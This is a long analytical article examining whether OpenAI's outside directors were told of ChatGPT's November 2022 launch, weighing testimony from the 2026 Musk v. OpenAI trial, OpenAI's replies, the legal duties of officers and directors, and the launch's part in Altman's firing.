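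In the part of Toner's deposition that the court played on 7 May, she was asked how the directors had carried out the firing. Field and Lopatto (2026) reported that they had acted without letting Altman or Brockman give their side, pulling the two men's personnel files, or consulting Microsoft or other investors. This may well be a fair criticism of the board's judgment, but it has no bearing on whether Toner remembers how she heard about ChatGPT.

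Several things make her believable on that. She told the same story on the podcast and under oath in her deposition. The clarification Mowshowitz obtained made the charge against Altman less serious. Her remark about being used to an uninformed board does not flatter her, because it raises the question of why she and the others had put up with it. A director who wanted to play up the incident would more likely have said she was shocked.

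The three accounts are not fully independent. The podcast had been public for about a year or more when McCauley gave her deposition, and for almost two when Zilis testified, so both could have been influenced by Toner's version. McCauley also shares Toner's interest in defending the firing. Zilis, though, is biased towards Musk. It would be quite a coincidence if two people with such different motives had invented the same omission, particularly when any of the other directors could have contradicted them. OpenAI's reply, that ChatGPT was a modest preview of a model already in use, is mostly about how much the omission mattered.

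It is therefore very likely that nobody notified the board as a body of the launch and that Toner learned of it from Twitter. The other outside directors probably didn't know in advance either, but this is less certain because three of them have given no account. It is plausible that the directors protested together soon afterwards, but the only evidence is the account of one witness with a poor memory for documents.

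### The verdict

Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors decided unanimously that he had sued too late. They deliberated for less than two hours, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she accepted it and dismissed the case. PBS reported that Musk promised to appeal.

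The jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint, as Fortune (2026) noted. The law gave him three years to sue, and he filed in 2024. The jurors found that he had known about OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). That was before ChatGPT existed, so they could reach their verdict without deciding whether Toner, McCauley and Zilis were telling the truth about its launch.

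A ruling on the merits might not have settled the matter either. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had misused a charity's assets, and the launch came up only as evidence of how Altman treated the board. While McCauley's deposition was playing, Lopatto wrote on The Verge's blog that Musk seemed mainly to be reminding the world that Altman was untrustworthy, and that this had little to do with Musk's donations or any promises made to him.

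## What has OpenAI answered, and does the answer hold?

OpenAI's side answered Toner's podcast interview within two days. Bret Taylor, who became board chairman after the upheaval of November 2023, sent the podcast a statement. On 30 May 2024 he and fellow director Larry Summers replied to Toner and McCauley in The Economist, and Altman took a question about the launch at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Between them they argued that ChatGPT was a small experiment with a model people could already use, that OpenAI had not expected its success, and that the board had discussed a release plan. None of them said that anyone had told the outside directors about the launch beforehand.

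### The replies of May 2024

Taylor's statement to the podcast did not address the launch. BNN Bloomberg (2024) quoted him as saying he was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". He then cited the law firm WilmerHale's review of Altman's removal.

In The Economist, Taylor and Summers devoted two sentences to ChatGPT, which Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reproduced. They described it as "a research project to learn more about how useful its models are" for conversation, and added that GPT-3.5, the model behind it, "had already been available for more than eight months". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*, they also argued that nobody could have foreseen the commercial success. That claim isn't quite in the two sentences,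 but their opening words, "Although perhaps difficult to remember now", suggest it.

Neither man was a director in 2022, so neither knew firsthand what Altman had told the board. They wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" over six months, but a chief executive who had just been fired and reinstated had good reason to be forthcoming with his new directors. Their better source was the WilmerHale review, which they had overseen and which covered more than 30,000 documents. If the review had found a message telling the old board about ChatGPT, this article would have been the obvious place to mention it. But lawyers may have advised them not to quote from the review, so their silence is only modest evidence that no such message exists.

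Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, interviewed Altman by video at the AI for Good conference. Thompson said Toner had called the board's oversight dysfunctional and had said the directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter, and he asked whether that was accurate. According to the transcript published by Digital Watch Observatory, Altman replied, "I respectfully, but very significantly, disagree with her recollection of events." He declined to give "a line-by-line refutation". He said OpenAI had called ChatGPT a low-key research preview at the time and had not expected what followed, but had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan". He added that GPT-3.5 had been available for about eight months, and that OpenAI had long since finished training GPT-4 and was working out how to release it gradually.

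Altman's first sentence sounds like a denial, but Thompson had put two claims to him at once, and Altman never said which he disputed or what he remembered instead. The details he gave explain why he might not have announced the launch to the board. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, an online post fairly sympathetic to him, concludes that he "appears to accept this claim". That is a fair reading, though someone who dislikes public quarrels might have answered the same way. Thompson asked whether he wanted to leave it there, and he did. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI's Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit* noted that Thompson's magazine had signed a deal with OpenAI the day before.

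Together, the replies make a reasonable defence. A chief executive can't tell a part-time board about every release and must choose which to mention based on what he expects at the time. Developers had been using GPT-3.5 since March. OpenAI was adding a chat window and training the model to behave better, and most staff guessed that tens of thousands of people would use it. The directors had already seen GPT-4, a far stronger model, and had discussed how to release it. On this view, they knew about the development that mattered, and not telling them about ChatGPT looks scandalous only because it became so popular in December. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* says the charge gets its "intuitive force" from that popularity, which everyone agrees was unexpected.

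### How much of ChatGPT was new

Taylor and Summers had their dates right. OpenAI's developer documentation lists the model text-davinci-002, released in mid-March 2022, as part of the GPT-3.5 family. That was eight and a half months before ChatGPT's release. People could build software on the model through OpenAI's API or type to it in the Playground, a web page for trying out models.

Some developers already used OpenAI's model for conversation before ChatGPT. In a January 2025 essay quoted by Fast Company Middle East, Altman recalled that OpenAI had watched people in the Playground and "knew that developers were really enjoying talking to the model". That supports the claim of continuity, since ChatGPT grew out of that use.

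The older model could hold a conversation if a user set out the exchange as a script and had the model write the next line, but the user had to include the earlier lines with each request. ChatGPT included them automatically. OpenAI had also trained it for dialogue, as its launch post describes. Human trainers first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these conversations. Trainers then ranked several possible replies to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that predicted how highly a person would rate a reply, then repeatedly adjusted the chatbot towards replies that scored well.

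OpenAI had trained the March model to imitate good answers but had not put it through the ranking stage. The first GPT-3.5 model for developers that had gone through that stage, text-davinci-003, came out on 28 November 2022. So Taylor and Summers were right that the underlying model had been available for more than eight months, but a version with the kind of training that made ChatGPT pleasant to talk to had been available for only two days when ChatGPT launched.

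| | GPT-3.5 model of March 2022 | ChatGPT at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Developers | The general public |
| Access | Programming interface and Playground | A chat page on the web |
| Price | By amount of text, after a free trial allowance | Free |
| Further training | Imitating good answers to instructions | Imitating dialogues, then learning from rankings of replies |
| Conversation | User or developer supplied the earlier lines | Program kept track of the exchange |

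None of these changes was a scientific breakthrough, but they affected who would use the model and how easily. Xataka On's *We Learned About ChatGPT on Twitter* describes ChatGPT as the first free access to a powerful language model that could hold a natural conversation. That is slightly too strong, because the Playground already had a trial allowance, but few people outside the software industry had reason to open a developer account.

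Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI when ChatGPT launched, thought the differences between ChatGPT and the earlier model supported the company's case. In a comment on Toner's interview, quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, he wrote that the base model had been public since March, that ChatGPT was "a much more aligned and 'safe' version", and that he was "confused as to why this was such a big deal". "More aligned" here means better at doing what people want and at refusing what it shouldn't do.

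Mayne had a point about the model. Its training made it more likely to refuse harmful requests, and Schulman's team had judged it somewhat more accurate than the models people could already use. A director worried about OpenAI releasing a dangerous new capability would have had little reason to object.

But the harm a product does depends on how many people use it, and for what, as well as on how often it goes wrong. If, for illustration, the new training halved the share of conversations that went badly while the number of conversations rose tenfold, five times as many would go badly even though the model was safer. OpenAI did not expect use to grow as much as it did, so Mayne could say that, given the November forecasts, ChatGPT still looked like an improvement. His argument would then depend on the forecasts as well as on the training. It also concerns whether the release was wise, whereas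 Toner's complaint was that the board hadn't heard about it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticized OpenAI's reply in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. An anonymous post on X, viewed about 200,000 times, had argued that the board couldn't have been surprised by ChatGPT because GPT-3.5 was already public. Marcus answered that the earlier version was a "backend tool" for programmers, while the one that went viral was a consumer product, designed in ways that made it seem human. He wrote that the consumer product prompted the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay on the dangers of counterfeit people, and that the board "should have been apprised that this was in the works."

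Marcus calls the word-by-word appearance of ChatGPT's replies a gimmick, which is a poor example because language models do produce text a piece at a time. His larger point is good, because people may mistake a program for a person, or trust it too much, precisely when it talks well, and training it to talk well does not remove that risk. Altman was more cheerful in Geneva, where he said users had understood very quickly that ChatGPT was an AI and what its limitations were. He also said OpenAI had tried versions that avoided the word "I", which tended to frustrate people. Experience may have proved Altman right about how most users would react, but nobody could have known this in November 2022, and ChatGPT's human manner was a design choice that directors could reasonably have asked about.

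Marcus also accused Taylor and Summers of answering the wrong charge. He wrote that Toner had complained about candour, but they defended OpenAI's record on safety and never used the word "candour". He is mostly right, because their two sentences on ChatGPT would be a good reply to the charge that OpenAI had recklessly released an untried model, but are a weak reply to the charge that Altman hadn't told the board. Marcus goes too far, though, in calling their article close to defamatory, since what it said about ChatGPT was accurate.

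### Whether a modest forecast excuses the silence

The staff's betting pool shows that OpenAI's expectations really were low, and that affects how much blame Altman deserves. It would be unfair to treat him as if he had knowingly hidden the most successful consumer product in years. A director reading an honest email from him on 29 November would have learned about a free demonstration that might interest tens of thousands of people, and might well have raised no objection.

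However, expected popularity is only one reason to tell a board about a launch. Altman knew, whatever the forecast, that he was opening the models to the general public ahead of GPT-4. A forecast of modest use made a long board discussion unnecessary, but he could still have sent the board a three-line message.

The forecast also could easily have been wrong. Taylor and Summers called ChatGPT a project to learn how useful the models were in conversation. A company that releases a product to find out how the public will respond can't be very sure of the response beforehand. Calling the release research also doesn't remove it from the board's oversight, since the nonprofit's founding purpose covers research as well as distribution.

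OpenAI told Microsoft about the launch beforehand, which makes it difficult to argue that the launch was too small to mention to anyone outside the staff. Microsoft needed to know so it could prepare servers, a reason that didn't apply to the directors. But Altman's colleagues had evidently considered who outside the company should know, and they do not seem to have included the outside directors.

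Altman's later account makes the launch sound less casual than his answer in Geneva did. In the January 2025 essay he wrote that a demonstration built around chat "would show people something important about the future". He told Bloomberg the same month that the rest of the company had asked him, "Why are you making us launch this?" He had reason to recall modest expectations in May 2024, when he was answering an accusation, and foresight in 2025, when he was describing a success. Both accounts can be true, because he could have thought the experiment important and still expected few people to try it. But if colleagues did object, Altman overruled them on a matter he considered important, so the launch was more than a routine update that the board happened not to hear about.

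*Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member): We learned about ChatGPT*, a discussion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that ChatGPT may have fallen below the bar for reporting to the board, but usefully suggests looking at what else came up in board meetings. Altman's silence about ChatGPT would be odd if he regularly told the directors about releases of this size, but consistent if he only ever brought them financing and major models.

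There is not enough public evidence to make that comparison. According to the part of Toner's deposition that Heath published, the directors had "fairly detailed discussions" from the summer of 2022 about which conflicts of interest were acceptable in a director, so the board had time for fine points of governance. It would be most informative to know whether the board had heard about DALL-E 2 in advance, because that was also a public release of a model with an uncertain reception. No account of the board's meetings covers this.

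The low forecast can explain why the board wasn't told before the launch, but not any silence afterward. Within days, no one at OpenAI could have thought ChatGPT too small for the board. Toner and Zilis complained about the lack of advance notice, but neither they nor Altman have said when he first wrote to the directors about the launch. If Altman sent them a message in the first week of December saying that the preview had become popular and that he should have mentioned it, the innocent explanation would be much more convincing.

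### Which release plan did Altman mean?

In OpenAI's reply, only Altman's remark about the release plan bears directly on what the directors knew, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest. He had no need to argue that the launch was low-key if he and the board had discussed it. But if it was too low-key to mention, their discussions were about something else.

His wording suggests that the release plan he says OpenAI discussed with the board was for GPT-4. He says that GPT-3.5 was already available, that GPT-4 had finished training, and that "we were figuring out a gradual release plan" for it. He doesn't connect the plan to any other release. This reading fits the demonstration of GPT-4 that the board saw in the summer of 2022, which would naturally have led to talk about releasing it.

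Microsoft's leaders were hearing about GPT-4 in the same period. Heath quotes a draft chapter from a book that Nadella nearly published, which describes a dinner at Bill Gates's house on 24 August 2022, where Altman went to demonstrate "a forthcoming release of ChatGPT powered by GPT-4". The name ChatGPT is an anachronism, since the team only settled on it the night before the launch. But the passage suggests that when Altman talked about a chat product that summer, he meant one that ran on GPT-4. It also shows how easily people later confused that product with ChatGPT, and Altman may have done the same in Geneva.

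A more generous interpretation is that Altman honestly thought of ChatGPT as the first step in a plan the directors had already agreed to, and so saw no need to go back to them. In the same interview, he explained OpenAI's policy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems early, watching what happens and improving them as society adjusts. A gradual plan for GPT-4 could have included releasing a weaker chatbot first. The directors might have agreed to that approach during the months of talk about a chat product that Altman has described.

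Executives chose this launch only in mid-November, so earlier discussions could have covered a chatbot in general but not the decision to release this one in two weeks. And if the directors had talked "a lot" about a plan centred on GPT-4, they had more reason to expect Altman to tell them when he changed the order, which he didn't do.

Zilis's testimony also counts against the idea that the board already knew. She said the directors protested after the launch, and it is hard to see why they would have if ChatGPT had been part of a plan they had gone over together.

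Altman had a chance to clear this up under oath on 12 May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, listed witnesses who had called Altman untruthful, including Toner and McCauley. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. He attributed his firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. According to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, he said "I was not trying to deceive the board" and that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

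That answer is about his intentions, but Toner's charge about ChatGPT doesn't depend on them, since he could have meant no harm and still not have told her. The reports of his testimony mention no question about who knew of the launch beforehand. In Lopatto and Field's (2026) live blog, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, ChatGPT comes up during his testimony as the reason OpenAI needed more computing power in 2023. Molo spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar, until the judge told him to move on, and seems to have preferred the general accusation to specific incidents. Altman did say that he thought highly of Zilis and had "valued her counsel" as a director, which fits poorly with any suggestion that she had invented the board's protest.

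Taylor testified on the same day. DW reported what he said about a takeover offer for OpenAI from a group led by Musk's company xAI, but reported nothing from him about the launch. Brockman was chairman in 2022 and would have known what was on the board's agenda. Khaleej Times summed up the testimony of Brockman, Musk and others as a history of conflicts over how to fund OpenAI's growth and whether Musk should run it.

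OpenAI's own records could settle the matter. The most useful would be any messages from Altman or Brockman to the outside directors in the two weeks before the launch. Dated drafts of the release plan would show whether it ever included a free chatbot on GPT-3.5, and the minutes and slides from that autumn's board meetings would show whether the directors saw that part. If they did, Altman's answer was substantially right, and the directors lacked only the date. If the plan covered only GPT-4, his statement in Geneva was true but concerned a different release.

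The minutes of the meeting at which Zilis says the directors complained would be nearly as valuable, because they date from before the firing and the lawsuit. They might show Altman telling the directors that they had already discussed the launch, which would mean he was giving his present account long before the dispute. An apology from him would leave little doubt that he hadn't told them beforehand.

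## Did keeping the board uninformed break any rule or duty?

Altman probably broke no written rule by launching ChatGPT without telling the outside directors, and a court would have been unlikely to hold him liable. But officers have a general duty to pass important information to the people they work for, even if no one asks, and he may well have fallen short of that duty. The directors also had duties, including making sure such information reached them.

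### Had the board set a rule?

The bylaws OpenAI adopted in 2016 do not mention telling directors about product launches. Under them, the treasurer must supply financial reports "as required", and the secretary must keep full records of the board's proceedings. The president has no similar duty to report, but must carry out any other duties the board prescribes.

Because of that general obligation, the board could easily have created a notice rule. At any meeting, the six outsiders had enough votes to require Altman to tell the directors about each public release a week ahead. To pass the rule by email, they would have needed his agreement, because the bylaws allow the board to act without a meeting only if every director consents.

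The board could have passed such a resolution privately or put a similar clause in a later version of the bylaws, but it probably did neither. Toner, McCauley and Zilis are not reported to have mentioned one, and Musk's lawyers would have had every reason to show it to the jury, because it would have meant that Altman had disobeyed his board.

*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a 2024 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, focuses on the missing rule. It accepts that Toner's claim is true, but argues that to call the episode misconduct "we'd need evidence that the board set clear expectations which Sam then broke". Requiring such evidence is a reasonable protection for a chief executive, who makes hundreds of decisions that a director might later wish to have known about. Without an agreed standard, directors can pick out the omissions that turned out to matter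 and forget the rest.

Altman could have behaved badly without breaking a rule. A chief executive should know what to report without being told, because he knows what is coming and directors can't list in advance things they haven't heard of. A finance director who finds that the company will miss its payroll, for example, doesn't wait for a resolution before telling the board. But nobody doubts that a board would want to know about a missed payroll. In November 2022, the ChatGPT launch ranked somewhere between that and a minor change to the Playground, so anyone who faults Altman on these grounds still has to argue that it was important enough to report.

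The board could also have expected notice if Altman usually told it about releases of this size, but no public evidence shows whether he did. A director's request for information would have been a stronger reason to expect notice. If a director had asked what products were coming and received an answer that left out ChatGPT, that would look close to deception. No former director is reported to have said this happened.

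### What an officer owes the board

In law, a chief executive is an agent, someone who acts on behalf of another person or body, the principal, and under its control. Altman's principal was the corporation, and the board acted for it. American courts often follow the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of the case law. Section 8.11 requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts if he has reason to know that the principal would want them, or if they are material to his duties. The principal can widen or narrow this duty by instruction, and the agent need not pass on anything that he has a stronger duty to someone else to keep secret.

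Altman knew about the launch, and no known duty of secrecy stopped him from telling the directors. He might have worried about Zilis's ties to Musk or Hoffman's to Inflection, but he could have raised that with the other directors. So the main question under section 8.11 is whether he had reason to know that the directors would want to hear about the launch.

The nonprofit's public purpose, the months of talks about a chat product that Altman has described and the change to the release plan all suggested that the directors would want to be told about the launch. The low forecasts, GPT-3.5's earlier release and the apparent lack of any request from the board suggested that they might not. Toner's remark that she was used to the board being uninformed also helps Altman a little, because a principal who accepts limited reports gives the agent reason to believe they are enough.

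Altman probably should have told the board, since the duty requires only a reasonable effort to share what the principal would want to know.

Altman's lawyers could have argued that the board knew about the launch because Brockman, its chairman, did. Telling the right representative of an organisation often counts in law as telling the organisation. But Brockman was also an executive credited in the launch post, and the outside directors were there to oversee him as well as Altman. Letting two executives inform the board by telling each other would defeat the purpose of having outside directors.

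Even if Altman breached this duty, a court probably would have done little about it. A corporation that sues an officer for damages normally has to show a loss, and ChatGPT made OpenAI one of the best-known companies in the world. The board's practical remedy was to dismiss him, which it could do without proving a breach because officers serve "at the pleasure of the Board" under the bylaws.

Delaware, where OpenAI was incorporated, also has case law on candour among directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all directors, so any such duty applied to each of them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (2020) quotes the state's courts on directors' "unremitting obligation" to deal candidly with one another. The article concerns a case with very different facts, so the obligation may not extend to the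 ChatGPT launch, though its wording seems broad enough to cover it.

In the Delaware Supreme Court's *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020), shareholders sued John Haley, chairman and chief executive of the consulting company Towers Watson. Haley had led the company's merger negotiations, and the shareholders alleged that he had not told his board about a proposal for his pay at the merged company. A lower court dismissed the claim, partly because it thought the proposal would not have been material to the board. The Supreme Court disagreed and let the case go ahead, but it decided only that the allegations, if true, would support a claim.

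According to *Conflicts of Interest* (2020), a note on the website DealLawyers, the shareholders in *Haley* first had to allege that the director was "materially self-interested" in the transaction. They then had to allege that he hid this interest and that a reasonable director would have considered it significant when judging the deal.

The ChatGPT launch fits this test poorly. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and nobody has identified a personal gain that he expected from a free chatbot. Haley's board was also deciding on a merger, and the missing fact could have changed its decision, whereas OpenAI's board was not voting on ChatGPT. But the test's standard for importance, the view of a reasonable director, still applies, so Altman's own belief that the launch was minor would not have settled whether it was important.

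There is little other guidance on this question. Morris James, a Delaware law firm, noted in its comments on *Haley* that there is less case law on what directors must disclose to each other than on what they must disclose to shareholders. The cases don't clearly settle whether Altman broke Delaware law.

### What the directors could and should have found out

OpenAI's bylaws gave each director the right to inspect its books and records, and section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation statute also gives directors this right. If management refuses, the director can go to the state's Court of Chancery, where the corporation has to show that the director's purpose is improper.

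A director who wanted the release schedule in November 2022 therefore had a strong right to see it, and could have started by emailing Altman. But executives settled on launching ChatGPT so late that a director who read the schedule on 1 November might have found GPT-4 on it but not ChatGPT. To learn of such a late change, the board would have needed an arrangement for managers to report changes as they made them.

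Delaware law expects directors to try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them, as the Court of Chancery said in *Caremark* (1996). They are liable only for a serious failure, such as making no attempt at all. The state's Supreme Court applied the principle in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. According to the shareholders' complaint, Blue Bell's board had no committee on food safety and no regular procedure for managers to report on it. Managers had received test results that showed contamination, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The court let the shareholders' suit go ahead.

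Releasing AI models was about as central to OpenAI's purpose as food safety was to Blue Bell's business, so a board with no regular way of hearing about releases had a gap similar to that of Blue Bell's board. But the *Caremark* cases mostly concern illegal conduct or serious harm that a company failed to notice, and the ChatGPT launch was neither. OpenAI's directors had also made some effort, since they had seen GPT-4 and received reports on safety procedures. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had repeatedly given them "inaccurate information" about those procedures. If so, the directors had a reporting system of sorts, and part of the fault lay in the inaccurate information they received through it.

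Nobody was likely to sue over this anyway. Shareholders brought the *Haley* and *Marchand* cases, and the nonprofit has no shareholders. State attorneys general can take action against charities, but they would not normally do so because a board heard about a free chatbot a few days late.

### The expert witnesses

Nonprofit boards usually expect more of a chief executive than the legal minimum. On 7 May 2026, Musk's lawyers called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to tell the jury about that customary practice. Schizer had never been an expert witness, but he had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years, Piedmont Exedra reported. He estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 from the case so far, at $1,500 an hour.

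Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, described actions he expected to prove Altman had taken and asked Schizer whether they were consistent with nonprofit custom. Schizer almost always said no. Nearly all his testimony was "couched as a hypothetical" (Lopatto and Field's live blog), because the jury had to decide what had happened. His testimony therefore doesn't help establish whether Altman told the board about ChatGPT.

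Some of the questions were about complaints that OpenAI had launched products without the board's knowledge, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report. Schizer said that a board and its chief executive need to work together to make sure the organisation follows its mission, and that "if the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem". The report doesn't make clear whether he was answering a question about ChatGPT. The only question it specifies was about Microsoft testing a version of GPT-4 without a safety review. "Withholding" also suggests a deliberate choice, and Altman may not have thought to tell the directors.

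Schizer's answer to Molo about the later dispute over GPT-4 Turbo applies more directly. Altman had allegedly skipped a safety review and falsely told colleagues that none was needed. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. By the same reasoning, ChatGPT's success does not excuse a failure to tell the board about it.

On cross-examination, Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, pressed Schizer on his ignorance of AI and his inability to put a value on OpenAI's technology. Schizer replied that he didn't need to understand AI to know what a nonprofit board is responsible for. That answer was good for most of his testimony but weaker for ChatGPT, because someone who knows nothing about language models can't easily judge whether a chat version of GPT-3.5 was important enough to report.

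Jackson also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. A lawyer for OpenAI asked whether Columbia, with its $16 billion endowment and about $2 billion from hospital operations, had strayed from its mission of education and research. Lopatto called the early part of the cross-examination "pretty weak" and thought the questions about Columbia worked better. None of the reported questions challenged Schizer's view that a chief executive should keep the board informed.

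OpenAI's experts do not seem to have challenged it either. Local News Matters reported that Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University, studied the 100 largest American charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries. Most of those he examined had less control over their subsidiaries than OpenAI's nonprofit had over its business. These findings help answer the charge that OpenAI's structure was strange, but they do not help Altman on whether the board should have been informed, since directors with unusually strong control need correspondingly good information to use it.

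John Coates of Harvard Law School said Schizer was repeatedly in error or flatly wrong. Coates's reported examples were all about money. According to Lopatto (2026), he said he would prefer 30% of a $200 billion company to a much larger share of a much smaller one. Musk's lawyers asked Coates about his own pay.

OpenAI had also planned to call Peter Frumkin, who holds posts at Oxford and the University of Pennsylvania. In a pretrial filing quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that follows AI lawsuits, OpenAI said he would discuss why nonprofits adopt hybrid structures, for example to raise capital and attract staff. Musk's side objected that OpenAI's nonprofit experts would repeat one another and asked the judge to allow only one. On the last day of testimony, OpenAI's third expert was Louis Dudney, a forensic accountant who had traced how the nonprofit spent Musk's donations.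 The coverage of that day does not mention Frumkin.

OpenAI's experts may not have addressed the subject because the judge gave each side a fixed number of hours, or they may have found nothing to dispute. Few governance specialists would argue that a chief executive may keep a board uninformed. They would be more likely to disagree about which facts he has to report. No expert is reported to have addressed that question for ChatGPT, and the jury never had to apply Schizer's opinions to the facts because it found that Musk had sued too late.

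### How much did the directors ask?

Nathan Labenz, whose company Waymark was an early OpenAI customer, has described a director who seemed surprisingly incurious. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), published days after the firing, Labenz says he got access to GPT-4 in August 2022 and joined the group of about 30 people testing it for dangers. After two months he concluded that the model was safe enough to release but that OpenAI did not have it under control, which made him worry about later models. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for the release, and staff said they couldn't tell him. Friends in AI safety suggested he talk to the board.

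The director Labenz spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was strong, but had not used it. She was confident she could get access if she ever wanted it. Labenz, who had been using the model as a customer for more than two months, could hardly believe this. OpenAI then dropped him from the testing group for talking to people outside the company. When the director looked into his concerns, staff said he was not to be trusted, and she wrote to him that she would deal with the matter internally.

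This account rests on Labenz's memory of a private conversation a year earlier, and he told the story while defending the board's motives. Toner's deposition does confirm that the board saw a demonstration that summer. Labenz puts the conversation a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. He doesn't name the director, but he refers to "her", which leaves Toner, McCauley and Zilis. All three later complained or agreed that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT. If Labenz has the story right, one of them had not tried OpenAI's most powerful model that autumn, though she thought she could have got access by asking. Even a director who spent only three hours a week on the job would have had time to try it.

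However, trying GPT-4 would not have told her about ChatGPT, and executives may not even have decided on the launch when she made her enquiries. She also asked staff about the concerns Labenz had raised, and they steered her away from him, a tester who had probably used the model more than almost anyone else. Labenz thinks that a director who didn't bother to try GPT-4 was at fault, and that Altman was too if he had failed to make clear how much attention it needed.

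Labenz was relieved when ChatGPT appeared. He called it "a major positive update" that OpenAI was testing its safety controls on a weaker model first. A director who had heard the plan from Altman might have felt the same and raised no objection. Advance notice is therefore less likely to have changed the launch, but Altman also had good news for the board and didn't share it.

The directors sometimes got information by asking for it. According to the passages of Toner's deposition that Heath published, D'Angelo heard other investors at a dinner wondering about the structure of OpenAI's startup fund. He emailed the board about it, and the directors learned from the exchange that Altman owned the fund. But D'Angelo knew what to ask only because he happened to hear that conversation.

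### After the complaint

If Zilis is right that the whole board protested about the launch soon afterwards, the natural next step was to adopt a rule that launches be reported to the board. No account of the trial mentions such a rule, and neither do the published parts of McCauley's deposition. In those parts, a lawyer listed Altman's failures to disclose things but did not call any of them a breach of an instruction to report launches.

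The outside directors initially had enough votes to pass such a rule. According to the dates in OpenAI's tax return, their majority shrank to four against three when Hoffman and Zilis left in February 2023, and the two sides were tied after Hurd left at the end of May. From then on, the outsiders needed at least one insider to vote with them or be absent. They may instead have accepted a promise from Altman to do better, which would have seemed friendlier.

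Altman could say that he hadn't realised the directors wanted to hear about a release of this size. After a protest, that excuse would not have worked again, even without a formal rule. But a later breach would have been much easier to prove if the directors had written down what they expected.

Over the same winter, according to Toner's deposition, the directors agreed on a clear standard for conflicts of interest, under which nobody should sit on the board while closely involved with a company training advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. In April 2023 Altman emailed them to say that D'Angelo's conflict had become too large, because Quora had a chatbot product called Poe. Toner replied that Poe ran on other companies' models and so wasn't a conflict under the standard, and D'Angelo kept his seat.

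## What part did the launch play in Altman's firing a year later?

The launch was one of the outside directors' complaints against Altman, but probably a minor one. On 17 November 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT came out, the board announced that it had dismissed him because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 750 employees threatened to quit. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

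The directors gave no examples in their announcement. That December, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the board had fired Altman over a lack of trust, not AI safety, but she would not discuss the details (Fortune, 2023). She seems to have first publicly included ChatGPT in the explanation in May 2024, on the podcast.

### One complaint among several

In her deposition, Toner said the directors had talked about "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". Fortune (2026) reported that the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley sorted the directors' worries into similar "buckets": resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns that senior executives had raised. If the ChatGPT launch belongs in any of these, it belongs in resistance to oversight.

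The launch did not set off the firing. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, and Field reported that she said Sutskever's and Murati's complaints had materially advanced the board's own concerns. The directors had known about the launch for many months by then, but the evidence from two of Altman's most senior colleagues was new.

Sutskever's vote also limits how much the launch can explain. The board had six members by November 2023, so removing Altman took four votes if everyone voted, and Sutskever's was one of them. He had tested ChatGPT the night before its release, so he could hardly have resented not being told, and there is no record that he told the outside directors. The launch can have been a personal grievance only for Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and D'Angelo has not spoken about it. McCauley agreed under oath that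 it contributed to the firing, but without it the directors would still have had all the complaints that persuaded Sutskever.

### The disputes over GPT-4

Several of those complaints involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint review body of OpenAI and Microsoft that was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft (2023) said in its response to the UK AI Safety Summit that the two companies set up the body's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. They used it for GPT-4, among other models. Toner said in her deposition that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson and colleagues. The published accounts of ChatGPT's launch do not mention a review by this body, and none of the former directors is reported to have said that ChatGPT needed one.

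Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This account comes from a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, based on insiders' accounts and summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman is not reported to have answered this allegation specifically. He might not have been lying if he mistakenly thought that approvals still under discussion were settled.

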